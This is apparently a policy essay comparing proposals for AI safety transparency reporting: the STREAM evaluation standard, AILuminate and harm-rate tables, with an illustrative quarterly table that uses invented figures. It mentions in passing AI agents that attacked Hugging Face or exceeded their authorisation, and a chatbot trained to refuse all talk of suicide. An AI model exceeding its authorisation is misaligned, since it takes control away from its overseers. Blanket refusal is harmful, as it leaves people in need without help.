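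STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test. A developer could therefore get full marks for an excellent account of a badly designed test, or of a test that showed its model to be dangerous.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example of how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, had both models pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. People who read only OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better at this than o1. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it, but OpenAI didn't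 warn readers that its own format might hide a difference between the models.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They counted 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to each other. Of the 23, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the reports, and seven were not met by any. For instance, none of the companies gave an example question or described a result that would have changed its conclusion.

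The companies also left out different information about the virology test. Google omitted the human score, and OpenAI and Anthropic omitted the error range. Each could have improved its report by adding the figure that the others published.

These reports predate STREAM, so they don't show whether developers will adopt it. All three graders had helped write the standard. To limit bias, two of them scored most of the tests separately, and they invited the companies to dispute the results.

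### The same test for everyone

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, has built a common test. *AILuminate* (2025) measures how chatbots respond to prompts meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise unwanted answers. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, some physical, some psychological, social or economic, and some that depend on the situation. Each chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent.

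A shared test removes the differences in prompts and grading that make system cards hard to compare, but its grades don't measure how often harm occurs. The test covers general-purpose chatbots, so it wouldn't have provided any warning about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

In its OECD report, OpenAI lists MLCommons' safety evaluations among the standards projects it contributes to. The listing is a sign of support, but it doesn't commit the company to publishing a grade with every new model.

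### Rates in real use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor want a company to publish how it defines and detects each kind of harm, and how often the harm occurred during the reporting period. The company would also describe its safeguards and analyse how well they worked. If the harm involved a breach of its rules, it would do the same for its enforcement.

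The proposals include harm that occurs without anyone breaking the rules. Someone may act on a chatbot's wrong answer about divorce law. A chatbot may also produce something harmful that nobody requested, such as a false accusation against a real person. Neither case would appear in a count of banned accounts.

The table compares the six proposals. "Not found" means that we found no evidence that a company has adopted the proposal or that anyone checks the reports, though either may be true.

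| Proposal | What it standardises | Units | How often | Who checks | Adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Headings | Numbers, lists and prose | Regularly, with no fixed interval | No checker named | Early versions for 14 companies in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Two required documents | Developer's choice | System card at each release | The developer certifies itself; lying is illegal | Similar duties in SB 53 |
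| OECD | Questions | Mostly prose | Yearly updates invited | Not found | 25 reports in the first round; more than 50 pledges for version 2.0 |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Description of a test | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion | With each model report | Any reader | Not found |
| *AILuminate* | The test | Five grades | Not found | MLCommons | OpenAI contributes to the project |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Harm rates | Frequency of each harm | Every reporting period | No checker named | Not found |

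None of the six proposals clearly requires usage figures and safety figures for the same period. Only Bommasani and colleagues explicitly put both in the same document, and they don't require the figures to cover the same dates, so a developer could report its number of users in March alongside a safety test from the previous June. Narayanan and Kapoor tie harm to a reporting period, but their list of required items doesn't include the total number of users.

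### What a quarterly table could look like

A table with both safety and growth figures could be very short. This example uses invented numbers for January to March 2027, for a company with one chatbot that runs on two models.

| Item | Company A's entry | What the definition has to settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 100 million in an average week | Whether to count people or accounts, and whether to include visitors who don't log in |
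| Weekly users who received a dangerous answer about self-harm | 0.010% (range 0.008% to 0.012%) | What makes an answer dangerous, who judges it, and whether the range covers the judges' mistakes as well as chance |
| Confirmed incidents | 12 | How serious an event must be, who confirms it, and whether it belongs to the quarter in which it happened or the one in which the company found it |
| Safety level of each deployed model | Model 1: High for biology; Model 2: below High | Whose thresholds apply, and whether the rating is for the model before or after safeguards |

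The second row works out to about 10,000 people a week, with a range of 8,000 to 12,000. Getting a range that narrow with simple random sampling requires a sample of about 960,000 users.

Now suppose that Company B runs an identical service. It has the same 100 million people in an average week, the same 10,000 of them get dangerous answers, and its models behave in the same way. If nobody has settled the definitions, the two companies could honestly fill in the table like this:

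| Item | Company A | Company B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly users | 100 million | 130 million |
| Dangerous answers about self-harm | 0.010% (0.008% to 0.012%) | 0.0006% (0.0005% to 0.0007%) |
| Confirmed incidents | 12 | 1 |
| Safety level of each deployed model | Model 1: High for biology; Model 2: below High | Model 1: Level 3 protections; Model 2: Level 2 protections |

Company B looks bigger and far safer because it reported the number of users in its busiest week instead of an average one, and its harm rate as a share of answers instead of users. In an average week, its users get 25 answers each, or 2.5 billion in total. Of these, 15,000 are dangerous, and they reach 10,000 people because some people get more than one. A reader who multiplied Company B's reported harm rate by its reported user count would get only 780 people.

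The companies also define incidents differently. Company A counts every time an AI agent exceeded its authorisation, while Company B counts only events that harmed someone outside the company.

Shared definitions would make the first three rows identical but wouldn't fix the last one, because Company A rates what its models can do and Company B names the protections it uses. Until developers agree on thresholds, that row can only show changes within one company, and each entry should include the threshold used.

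### Objections

Publishing a harm rate gives a company a reason to lower it, even in ways that make no one safer. The company could narrow its definition of a dangerous answer, or train its chatbot to refuse to talk about suicide at all, which would leave people who need help without it. A shared definition would prevent the first, and publishing how often the chatbot refuses requests it should answer, beside the harm rate, would expose the second.

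Companies can cheat even on a standard test. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen as one warning from other industries. It designed its diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it, and researchers noticed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The closest equivalent for chatbots would be for outsiders to draw their own sample of conversations.

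Some details would help attackers, such as a list of the most effective jailbreaks or the full questions from a test about weapons. Under STREAM, a developer can leave out hazardous details without losing marks if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. It can also publish an example question with the name of the virus blacked out. A harm rate reveals much less. Knowing that 0.01% of a chatbot's users got a dangerous answer about self-harm doesn't help anyone build a weapon or trick the chatbot. A comparison between companies might steer attackers towards the weakest chatbot, but they can also find it by trying several.

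A company that searches hard for harm and publishes what it finds will also look worse than one that publishes nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor hope that silence will come to damage a company's reputation too, and a blank row in a standard report would at least make the silence visible. The history of social media only partly supports this hope. Six technology companies published transparency reports in 2012. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance, the number rose to more than 60 by 2015 and 88 by 2021. New voluntary reporting from major platforms then fell steeply, and X stopped updating its reports. Since public pressure worked for about a decade and then weakened, the objection is a good argument against relying on voluntary reports, but a weak one against a rule that applies to every large developer.

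Anthropic argues against detailed rules on the grounds that evaluation methods go out of date within months. This is convincing for the tests themselves, which become saturated, but much less so for the definition of a weekly user or a rule that harm rates must come from a random sample.

Standards can also change. McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM version 1 and expect to revise it, and the OECD replaced its questionnaire after less than 16 months. STREAM also lets developers switch tests at any time, as long as they describe the new test properly.

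Lawyers may worry more about how a harm rate could be used in court. The America First Policy Institute argues in *Expert Insights* that mandatory disclosure would provide evidence for negligence and defamation suits, which it considers a benefit. Developers presumably disagree, and Bommasani and colleagues list liability among the reasons a company might leave a row blank.

Keeping its estimate of a harm private doesn't fully protect a company, since a US court can order it to hand over internal documents. The company may therefore decide that it is safest never to measure the harm, which is the worst outcome for users. A legal duty to measure it would remove that option, and lawmakers could limit how plaintiffs may use an estimate made carefully and in good faith.

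In the United States, a company can also argue that forced disclosure violates its right to free speech, as xAI has done against a California law on generative AI transparency. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amicus Brief* replies that courts should apply a more relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. A duty to publish the number of weekly users or confirmed incidents would fit that description fairly well. A duty to publish a harm rate would be easier to challenge, because a company could object to the government's definition of a dangerous answer.

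Measuring harm also requires someone to look at private conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company needs only a small sample, but a rare harm requires a large one, such as the 960,000 users in the illustration. Software could do most of the screening. If it flagged 0.1% of these users, people would have to read the conversations of about 960 of them, plus a random selection of the rest to find out what the software had missed. The company could remove names first and publish only totals. Many developers already pay people to read flagged conversations, so the extra intrusion would be modest. The sample would leave out customers whose data the developer doesn't keep, so the table should also state how much of the chatbot's use the harm rate covers.
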